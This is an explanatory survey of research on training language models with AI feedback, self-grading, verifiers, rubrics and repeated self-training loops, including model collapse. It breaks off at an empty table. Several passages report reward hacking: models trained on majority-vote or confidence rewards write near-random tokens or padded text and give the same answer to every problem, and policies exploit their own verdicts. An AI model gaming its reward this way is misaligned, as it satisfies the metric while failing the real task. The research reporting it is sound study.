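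The training still used a lot of human data. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and a model wrote the rest. People also made 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, and the preference model was trained on these and the AI labels.

### AI feedback against human feedback

A fairer comparison is to train the same model twice, changing only whether the verdicts come from humans or an AI. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison at Google, which trained a small version of PaLM 2 and used a large version as the AI judge. The judge tended to favour one position, so the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. Human graders then assessed the trained models.

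| What the human graders found | After human feedback | After AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless (starting model 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, the graders preferred the AI-trained policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, not a significant difference. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

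Little of the gain came from a larger judge passing its knowledge to the policy. When a judge the same size as the policy labelled the summaries, graders still preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tried having the small judge score each new answer directly, without a reward model, which had learned from the policy's early answers and could go out of date as the policy changed. Graders preferred the resulting policy to the one trained with the same-size judge and a reward model 60% of the time.

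Human judgement also entered the AI labels indirectly. Lee and colleagues chose the judge's instructions for each task by testing which version agreed best with people on 3,000 to 4,000 labelled examples. The summarising policy had first learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. An ordinary reader can tell which of two answers is better on these tasks, so the result is weak evidence about work that people find hard to grade. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue, but that a bias in the judge can distort what the policy learns.

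### An evaluator that learns from planted mistakes

Newer evaluators often reason in writing before they give a verdict. Lee and colleagues found that this consistently brought verdicts closer to those of people. Many newer evaluators also follow a written list of criteria, or rubric. Researchers now train models specifically to judge, which raises the question of who supplies the right verdicts for that training.

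Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, avoided human verdicts by making one answer in each pair worse on purpose. Their method at Meta works like this:

1. Take an instruction that a real user wrote. They used 20,582 that called for reasoning, from a public collection of chatbot conversations called WildChat.
2. Have a model answer it.
3. Have the model invent a similar but different instruction and answer that one well. This second answer reads well but misses the original request, so it counts as the loser.
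4. Show the evaluator the original instruction and both answers in random order, and sample 15 written judgements.
5. Keep one judgement that picks the intended winner. If there is none, drop the example.
6. Train the evaluator to imitate the judgements it kept, then go back to step 4 with the improved evaluator.

The evaluator started as Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs where the better answer is known, its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds of training. When trained instead on about 10,000 human annotations, the same starting model reached 85.6%.

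| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.9 | 69.0 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.2 | 85.7 | 91.5 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 78.5 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| MT-Bench, agreement with people | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| HelpSteer2, agreement with human scores | 65.5 | 68.4 | 71.0 |

The improvement was much smaller on the two tests that measure agreement with people's opinions of ordinary answers. This may be partly because many losing answers in the hard chat category, like those in the training pairs, were written for a slightly different instruction. An evaluator can become very good at spotting answers to the wrong question without getting much better at spotting the mistakes a policy makes when answering the right one.

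Wang and colleagues removed human verdicts from this stage of training, but they depended on a large supply of human instructions. Their starting model had also already learned from human preferences.

### A verifier trained with the solution in view

Training on planted mistakes teaches an evaluator to choose between answers. Finding the faulty step in a plausible proof is harder, and labeling the proof "wrong" doesn't identify that step. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) noticed in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* that a model that can't find the flaw on its own often can when it is also given a correct solution, because it then only has to compare the two texts.

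They turned this into training data. One copy of the model, $V^\star$, sees the problem $x$, an attempt $y$ and the reference solution $y^\star$, and writes a verdict and a criticism. Another copy, $V_\theta$, sees only the problem and the attempt, and learns to write what the informed copy would have written:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\; D\big(V_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y)\,\big\|\,V^\star(\cdot\mid x,y,y^\star)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

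$D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, trains the verifier to judge whether the attempt is correct. After training, the verifier works without references.

Wu and Raghunathan first tested the trained verifier with an unchanged policy, Qwen3-8B. The policy wrote a solution, then revised it in response to criticism for up to 20 rounds. On hard maths problems, accuracy reached 27.4%, compared with 20.6% when the untrained model criticised its own work. On the science questions the policy had found hardest, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 1.5% to 21.0%, while untrained criticism raised it to 2.1%. Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times larger, scored 8.0% on those questions, but it had a single attempt and no revisions.

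The verifier also helped during training. The researchers took a policy that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve and trained it further in the loop of criticism and revision, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. On hard problems, its first-attempt accuracy with no verifier present rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of extra training without the verifier produced no gain.

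| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Policy starts from half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Policy criticises its own attempts | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Trained verifier criticises the attempts | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Self-criticism, which needs no reference solutions, gave most of the improvement on first attempts. The trained verifier mattered more once the policy could keep revising.

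The method does not need humans to judge attempts or criticisms, but it does need problems that somebody has already solved. The references show the informed copy what a correct solution looks like, and in every row of the table the reward compares the final answer with a known one. A model could write the references instead, but an error in them would train the verifier to criticize correct work. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the approach extends to code and open-ended reasoning.

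### Learning from criticism

Criticism can also teach a policy directly. In one of the methods from their 2026 experiments with written feedback, Song and colleagues trained the policy to give on its first attempt the answer it would have written after criticism. The update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(y_1) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)\Big], \qquad b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(y_0^i)$$

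where $x_0$ is the question, $y_0^i$ are the $N$ first answers, $y_1$ is an answer written after criticism, and $R$ is the reward.

Suppose two of eight first answers are right, and criticism makes all eight second answers right. If $b$ were the mean reward of the second answers, as in GRPO, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Setting $b$ to the mean reward of the first answers gives each second answer an advantage of 0.75.

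The learner was Llama-3.1-8B and the critic was Qwen3-235B. All scores below are for first attempts. The puzzle and maths scores came from programs or known answers, and the writing scores came from an AI judge.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, score only | Learning from second answers | Learning to predict the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
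| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| WritingBench, out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Performance improved most on the puzzles, where the test closely resembled the training. When the researchers replaced the criticism with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, the method was much less effective, so the content of the criticism mattered, not just the second attempt.

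Wu and Raghunathan used another method to separate the effect of verdicts from that of criticism. They always gave the policy perfect verdicts and varied only the criticism. Compared with just saying the answer seemed wrong, criticism from an untrained verifier added 5.2 percentage points on hard problems, and criticism from their trained verifier added another 3.2.

But a critic 30 times the learner's size can explain how to solve a problem while pointing out a mistake. Song and colleagues did not compare their methods with a learner that only imitated the larger model's solutions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the criticism itself and how much from the larger model's knowledge. Wu and Raghunathan's result with self-criticism is better evidence on this point because it involved no larger model.

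### Rubrics for medicine and research

Most medical questions have no single correct answer to check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually after reading a reference answer. A judge then checks the policy's response against them. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

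$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For example, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. A response that meets the essential and optional criteria but misses the important one gets 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score from 1 to 10 worked better than this weighted sum.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians had written the grading criteria.

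| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a score without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the response with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Writing the criteria down first added about 8 points without any human answers, and reference answers added nearly 4 more. Rubrics written by people did no better than rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer. Training with the evaluators also beat training to imitate expert answers, though a test that awards points for each item covered may undervalue a short expert reply.

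HealthBench's criteria came from physicians, but the same small OpenAI model judged the responses during training and in the test. On a multiple-choice science test, which is a more independent measure, training with rubrics beat training with a plain score by up to 7% in relative terms, a much smaller margin than on HealthBench.

Later medical experiments disagree somewhat about how much doctors add. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that rubrics worked better after doctors had edited them. But a model's new rubrics for the same 7,034 questions, based on general principles drawn from the doctors' edits, worked just as well. The researchers could then extend this approach to 16,872 more questions that the doctors had never seen, though it still relied on the doctors' judgement.

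*ConRub-Med* (2026) removed doctors from rubric writing. Three models propose criteria, and a fourth keeps only those that all three support. If every response to a question gets the same score, another judge compares the responses in pairs and counts a preference only if it stays the same when the order is swapped. Two medical experts, who did not know which method had produced each rubric, found these rubrics more clinically relevant than rubrics written by a single model. The experts did not rate the trained model's answers, so the evidence for better answers comes from benchmarks, where the method ranked first among open models on six of nine tests.

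In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write research plans and had people grade the trained policy's work. To create the training data, a model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten things a good plan should include. This produced 6,872 goals for machine learning. During training, the policy saw only the goal. The AI grader, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, also saw the rubric, which made its job easier than the policy's even though it was no more capable. A limit on plan length kept the policy from covering more criteria just by writing more.

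Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. This is some of the best evidence that an AI evaluator can improve open-ended work as judged by humans, even when the evaluator isn't a stronger model. Nobody carried out the plans, though, so the experts' ratings were what Silver and Sutton call a prejudgement. For medicine and other sciences, a panel of AI models judged the plans, and the reported gains were 12–22%.

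The method also needs finished human research as the source of its goals and criteria. A rubric's usefulness also depends on how well the judge applies it. *MetaRubric* (2026) found cases where judges gave high marks for criteria even though the response lacked the required information.

### New abilities or better selection

All these experiments made good answers more frequent. They don't settle whether the policy can now do things that were beyond it, or whether it only finds more reliably the answers it could already give. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem, then

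$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 10% chance of solving one problem and a 2% chance of solving another, its average success rate on a single attempt is 6%, but it will almost certainly solve both given 256 attempts at each. If training raises the chance on the easier problem to 60% and lowers the chance on the harder one to zero, the single-attempt average rises to 30%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

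Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the original models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses did not explain the lead, because the original model reached the answer by at least one valid chain of reasoning on 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems it answered correctly.

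The rewards came from answer keys and program tests, so grading errors weren't the main cause either. An AI evaluator that gives only a score would face the same limit. By contrast, a small model trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 beat its original version at every $k$. This fits the idea that a stronger model's text can teach the policy solutions it doesn't already have.

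Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, answered that a falling pass@k can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts ($p$ is about 1/8), its pass@256 is already so close to 100% that more training on that problem cannot raise it. Yet ordinary training spends most of its updates on such problems, which narrows the policy's range of solutions. When they followed individual problems, they found some that the original model had failed 256 times and the trained model could solve, but more that the original model could solve and the trained model could not.

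Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests, even though the policy had no correct answer to reinforce. GRPO would provide no training signal from eight equal failures, but they gave each failure a negative reward. This lowers the probability of the wrong answers and leaves more for everything else, including solutions the policy hasn't tried. It partly avoids the coverage condition, under which training can't reinforce what the policy never samples.

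The gains were modest. With a refined version of the method, pass@256 on a 2025 competition rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three more solved. On two larger tests, the method did little more than prevent the usual drop.

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could eventually take a policy beyond what its original model could do. More passes over the same problems don't seem to achieve this. When Chen and colleagues went from 5 to 20 passes over the same 7,500 problems, single-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training problems, can take a model beyond what the original could do.

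A model's training before reinforcement learning also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found the usual narrowing when the model had already been trained to imitate solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning began directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. But 32 attempts may be too few to show the reversal that Yue and colleagues found with more attempts.

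The most recent results still suggest that training mainly selects among outputs the model could already produce. *Flat-RLVR* (October 2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO lost the ability to solve 6.3% of the problems the original model could solve and gained 5.4% that the original couldn't. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that training changed which outputs a model produced but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. That test is narrow, but its result also suggests selection.

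Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so in principle any solution was "already there" before training. But if training raises the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in ten, a user has gained an ability. It is more useful to ask how rare a solution can be before training fails to find it. In these experiments, training with scores alone sometimes found solutions the model had missed in hundreds of attempts, but lost others at about the same rate.

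Written criticism may widen the range of problems a policy can solve, because it changes what the policy tries next. In Wu and Raghunathan's strongest system, pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) generally rose during the first ten rounds of criticism and revision, so the policy was finding more solutions, not just producing the same ones more often.

### Which human inputs the experiments removed

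The entries describe the training stage that each experiment studied. All of the starting models had already learned from human text.

| Experiment | Text | Tasks | Reference answers | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: written principles | Kept | Partly removed: a model wrote most harmful prompts | Not needed | Removed for harmlessness, kept for helpfulness |
| Lee and colleagues: AI feedback | Kept | Kept | Human summaries kept for the first stage | Removed from the reward, kept for choosing the judge's instructions |
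| Wang and colleagues: planted mistakes | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Wu and Raghunathan: trained verifier | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Song and colleagues: written criticism | Kept | Kept for maths and writing; programs generate the puzzles | Kept for maths | Removed |
| Gunjal and colleagues: medical rubrics | Kept | Kept | Kept in the best version, removed in another | Removed |
| Goel and colleagues: research plans | Kept | Models extract them from human papers | Rubrics from human papers take their place | Removed |

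## Experiments that repeat the loop over many rounds

If one round of training on an evaluator's verdicts produces a better model, that model could both write and judge the outputs for the next round. Whether the gains continue depends largely on what enters the loop from outside. Much of the early evidence comes from loops with no evaluator, in which each model learns to imitate text that the previous one wrote.

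### Imitating a predecessor

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, started with OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. They then repeated these steps:

1. The current model reads each 64-token block of the original articles and writes the next 64 tokens. The continuations form a new dataset as large as the original.
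2. The next model learns to imitate the new dataset.
3. The researchers test that model on real articles, and it becomes the writer for the next round.

The metric was perplexity, the exponential of the average imitation loss, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the human articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Once model-written text replaced the articles, perplexity rose again, though the later models kept part of what the first had learned. When each round's data included a random 10% of the original passages, performance declined only slightly.

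Shumailov and colleagues call this decline model collapse, and rare content disappears first. Suppose one passage in 10,000 mentions a certain kind of church tower, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 passages. The chance that none of them mentions the tower is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

If none does, the tower is missing from the next model's training data, and nothing in the loop can bring it back. In the simplest mathematical version, where each model exactly copies the frequencies in its data, repeated sampling eventually leaves a single output. The language models didn't collapse to a single output, but later generations did write more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some strange sequences that it would never have produced. The researchers also generated text by searching for likely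 continuations instead of sampling at random, which probably removed some variety by itself.

*Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes an error in the theory, not in the experiments. The theory treats each round's data as a mixture of new model output, the previous round's data and the original data. The printed version set the wrong shares to zero, and the corrected version uses only output from the newest model.

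### Keeping the old data

Discarding the previous data every round is an unusual way to train a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared it with adding each round's output to all the data collected so far. They used language models with 9 to 125 million parameters and a dataset of short children's stories. In each round, they trained a new model from scratch on the current data and used it to generate another dataset as large as the first. The loss on stories like the originals rose from round to round when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

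For a simple linear model, the researchers proved why the two differ. If $c$ is the error after the first fit, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$\text{replace: } c\,n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: at most } c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < 1.65\,c$$

By round $i$, the newest data is only $1/i$ of the total, so its random error has a weight of $1/i$, or $1/i^2$ once squared. After ten rounds, the error is ten times $c$ if the data is replaced and at most 1.55 times $c$ if it accumulates. The larger quantity of data explains only part of this difference. When the researchers discarded the original stories but let the artificial dataset grow to the same size, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

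GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" data in the language experiment, so the result shows the value of keeping the first generation's data, even if humans didn't write it. Accumulation didn't fully preserve variety. In a parallel experiment with photographs of faces, the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and other accessories disappeared. The finding also puts a limit on the damage but doesn't imply that models will improve. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which accumulating too much artificial data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

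*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested the harsher version, with no older data mixed in, on much larger models, OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. The smaller model's average over six standard tests fell from 59.9% to between 58.4% and 59.0%, depending on how much human text it received as a prompt. The larger model's average fell from 65.3% to between 63.1% and 63.6%. The decline was slow compared with the collapse of Meta's policy when it imitated its own unjudged rollouts, but no setting produced a gain.

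Training on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings raised the smaller model's average to 60.6% and left the larger model's unchanged, so the generated text, rather than the extra training, caused the problem. Nakamura and colleagues also tried filters that kept only text to which the model assigned high, moderate or low probability. The best filter prevented a loss in the first round but did not improve the average.

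The researchers suspected a loss of variety, but their measure of it, based on the average similarity between texts, showed no consistent relationship with test scores. This is weak evidence that variety didn't matter, because an average over a whole corpus could easily miss the disappearance of rare subjects. The difference in quality was clear. GPT-4o preferred the original corpus to the smaller model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons after one round and in 98% after three.

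### Filtering each round's output

An evaluator can help in such a loop by removing bad examples before the next model sees them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good it needs to be in a simple classification problem. Suppose a share $p$ of the generated labels are wrong, and the evaluator keeps a right label with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, the next model learns the task perfectly if

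$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and learns the exact opposite if $p$ is larger. The condition just means that right labels must outnumber wrong ones among those the evaluator keeps. An evaluator that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones can tolerate an error rate of up to 82%. The jump to perfect accuracy assumes that the wrong labels are independent noise, not fixed errors.

Feng and colleagues then trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a problem where a program can check each answer. The model came within 1% of the correct values on 20.2% of problems. When it generated its 50 most probable attempts, at least one was that close on 60.4% of problems. The most probable attempt was that close on only 19.2%, so the model's own probabilities did not help identify its better answers.

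New models trained from scratch on as many as 10 million of the original model's unfiltered answers performed worse than the original. Training only on answers that an exact checker approved nearly doubled accuracy. When the researchers deliberately made the checker let through about half of the wrong answers, the new model still matched the original.

In a second experiment, a Llama-2 model learned to summarise news articles and then wrote summaries to train its successor. Selecting the summaries that shared the most words with human ones worked best. The successor also beat the original model when Llama-2 selected the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. Selection by the stronger Llama-3 was little better than chance, so a model that writes better summaries isn't necessarily a better judge of another model's. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection favours examples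 that are easy to learn. The larger pool of articles also added new information.

The experiments described so far cover a single round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* extends the summary experiment to 15 rounds with a much smaller model. When an evaluator filtered the summaries, accuracy rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while without filtering it stayed near its starting point. But the evaluator compared each summary with a human-written one, so every round used human reference answers.

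The same paper includes a clearer test of whether verdicts can transfer knowledge. A model learned to draw handwritten digits from only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, it drew new images, a second model trained on 60,000 real images scored how real they looked, and the first model retrained on the top-scoring 10% for each digit. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best result was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained directly on all 60,000 images. The verdicts had therefore transferred much of what the evaluator learned from images the first model never saw. With weaker evaluators, the first model stopped improving early or got worse.

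This supports the idea that a new model can learn from an old one's judgments, though handwritten digits are far simpler than prose. But the evaluator disproportionately rejected kinds of digit that were hard to draw, so the images lost some variety even as they looked better. The paper cites a mathematical result that repeated selection by a fixed reward leads to a model that produces only the highest-scoring outputs. An accurate evaluator doesn't prevent this, because it can give different scores to a common output and a rare one that are equally correct.

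### Models that grade themselves

In January 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta released *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, an influential early test of using a model as its own evaluator. They first trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human-written conversations and a set of graded answers. In each later round, the model wrote several answers to each new prompt, scored them out of five, and trained with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers.

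The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.9% after training on human examples, 15.4% after one round of training on its own judgments and 20.4% after two. Its rankings of other answers also agreed somewhat more often with people's. But a GPT-4 model judged the comparisons, and AI graders tend to favor longer answers. The model's answers more than doubled in length as its win rate rose. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the gains would last.

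A stricter experiment in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* used logic puzzles whose answers were known but never shown to the model. In each puzzle, every person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out who does which. Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, judged each of its own solutions several times. The researchers kept only the clear verdicts and used them to train the model with DPO. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test included puzzles with up to eight.

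| Training | All test puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One round of its own verdicts | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Two rounds | 43.3% | 20.3% |
| Three rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| One round with true answers | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| One round of its own verdicts, then one with true answers | 53.2% | 30.2% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the gain in the third is within the noise. The table shows results for the best of several rules for deciding which verdicts counted as clear. With two of the other rules, the third round lowered accuracy, and a developer without an answer key couldn't have known which rule to choose. A round of training on true answers still helped a great deal after the gains from the model's own verdicts had mostly run out.

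A larger Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, came much closer to the score from training with true answers when it could revise its solutions in response to its own criticism. It reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training with true answers. On puzzles like these, a good enough evaluator may almost replace true answers, although the extra attempts and verdicts need much more computing.

### Rewards from agreement and confidence

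A model can also grade itself without writing any verdict. One method samples $N$ answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one:

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}(y) = \text{majority}(y_1,\dots,y_N)\big]$$

The reward is 1 for agreeing with the majority and 0 otherwise. Another method rewards confidence, for instance through the average log-probability that the model gives to its own tokens:

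$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the imitation loss with its sign reversed, applied to text the model wrote. Both methods work without reference answers or human judgements, but they still need a supply of problems.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used majority votes among 32 answers to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With two of the three problem sets, the model's best accuracy on separate competition tests was roughly double its starting accuracy and about the same as when it was trained with the true answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while accuracy with true answers kept improving.

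By the end, the model was writing almost random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. A model that always answers "1" always agrees with itself, so it can meet the training objective perfectly without solving the problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak, and stopping training there. That works, but it reintroduces some reference answers and ends the improvement.

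### Why accuracy rises and then falls

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., March 2026) tested whether better settings would solve the problem. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on the same harder problem set, using majority votes and four kinds of confidence reward. For each method, they varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of rollouts and penalty for drifting from the starting model. Accuracy eventually fell with every method and under nearly all settings. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

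Rewarding an answer's total probability led to very short answers, because each added token multiplies the total by a number below 1. At 90% per token, a ten-token answer has a total probability of 35%, and a hundred-token answer has less than 0.003%. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive, but a model can raise its average by padding the answer with repetitive, predictable text. Results deteriorated most slowly with majority votes and with a reward for differing from a uniform distribution over tokens.

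He and colleagues explain the shared pattern as sharpening. Suppose the majority answer starts with probability $p$. If an update took full effect, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for change. The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant. If the constant is 2, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. Whether the answer is right doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so the outcome depends on the model's starting beliefs.

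Experiments on single problems are consistent with this. The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, it only became surer of the answer it already preferred. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

The starting model also affected how long training lasted before it collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by the 40th update and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about the 200th. A Qwen model of the same size that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning kept going, and more than 80% of its rewards matched the true ones. Among seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to test a model's potential, which they say takes little compute and needs no answer key. However, they define collapse by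 comparing the rewards with true answers, so a developer without a key would need another way to detect it.

Unexpectedly, using fewer training problems also made training more stable. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 updates, while runs with 512 or more led to reward hacking. The model improved on separate competition tests even after training on 32 problems where nearly every majority answer was wrong.

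He et al. suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour only locally. The model moved about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. They therefore recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a small set of questions just before it answers them, which may be useful but isn't a way to train on ever more data.

### How problems pull one another towards one answer

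Sharpening one problem at a time doesn't explain why a model ends up giving the same answer to all of them, or why more problems make this likelier. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offered an explanation in October. Imagine $N$ problems with two possible answers each, and let $z_i$ be the log-odds that the model gives the first answer to problem $i$. Part of $z_i$ belongs to that problem alone. The rest comes from a preference that all the problems share, such as a habit of answering "1". On average, training on majority votes changes the log-odds by

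$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F(z_i)$ is the push that problem $i$ gets from its own votes, $\overline{F}$ is the average push over all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared preference. With three votes per problem, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first answer. $F$ is positive when the first answer leads and negative when it trails.

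The first term raises the probability of the model's most likely answer to each problem. This effect slows as $N$ grows because training time is divided among $N$ problems. The second term pushes the model towards giving the same answer to every problem, and its strength doesn't depend on $N$.

If the problems lean toward different answers, their effects cancel out at first. But a small imbalance grows while most problems are undecided (with three votes, a probability between 21% and 79%). With more problems, each stays undecided for longer, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, all of them end up with the same answer. This number is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, so doubling the strength of the shared preference cuts it to about a quarter.

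Simulations matched these predictions. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared preference prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. Runs with larger problem sets or less confident starting models also collapsed more often, as He and colleagues had found. But Ding's forecasts of individual runs, based on the network's initial state, were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. The theory seems to identify a real mechanism, but developers can't yet use it to work out how many problems they can safely train on.

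As a remedy, Ding also tested a bonus for spreading answers evenly across the batch. This stopped one answer from taking over, but the network then collapsed along another shared direction and still lost accuracy. Answers can therefore vary and still be unrelated to the problems.

### A task that is easy to check

One closed loop that He and colleagues tested held up much better. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The player has to search for a combination that works but can check one with a single calculation. The researchers trained models on 4,000 of these puzzles and had each model judge whether its own answers worked.

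Around the 200th update, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy learned to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The version without that training succeeded with only one of two wordings of the request to check an answer.

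The researchers class this as an external reward, though the model itself still gave the verdict. The task had changed to one where a correct verdict was easy to reach. This is good evidence that a closed loop can last when judging an answer is much easier than producing one. It is less useful in practice, because an ordinary program can check a Countdown answer perfectly.

### Adding a fixed judge or a source of new tasks

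Other loops keep some part outside the model's control, or have the model write new problems so that it doesn't run out. EvoLM trains one model both to answer questions and to write the criteria for grading the answers, alongside a small, separate judge that never changes. In R-Zero, one copy of a model invents mathematics problems and another solves them. Absolute Zero, which sets itself programming tasks, relies on a program that runs code.

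| System | Tasks | What stays fixed | Length of the run | Result outside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
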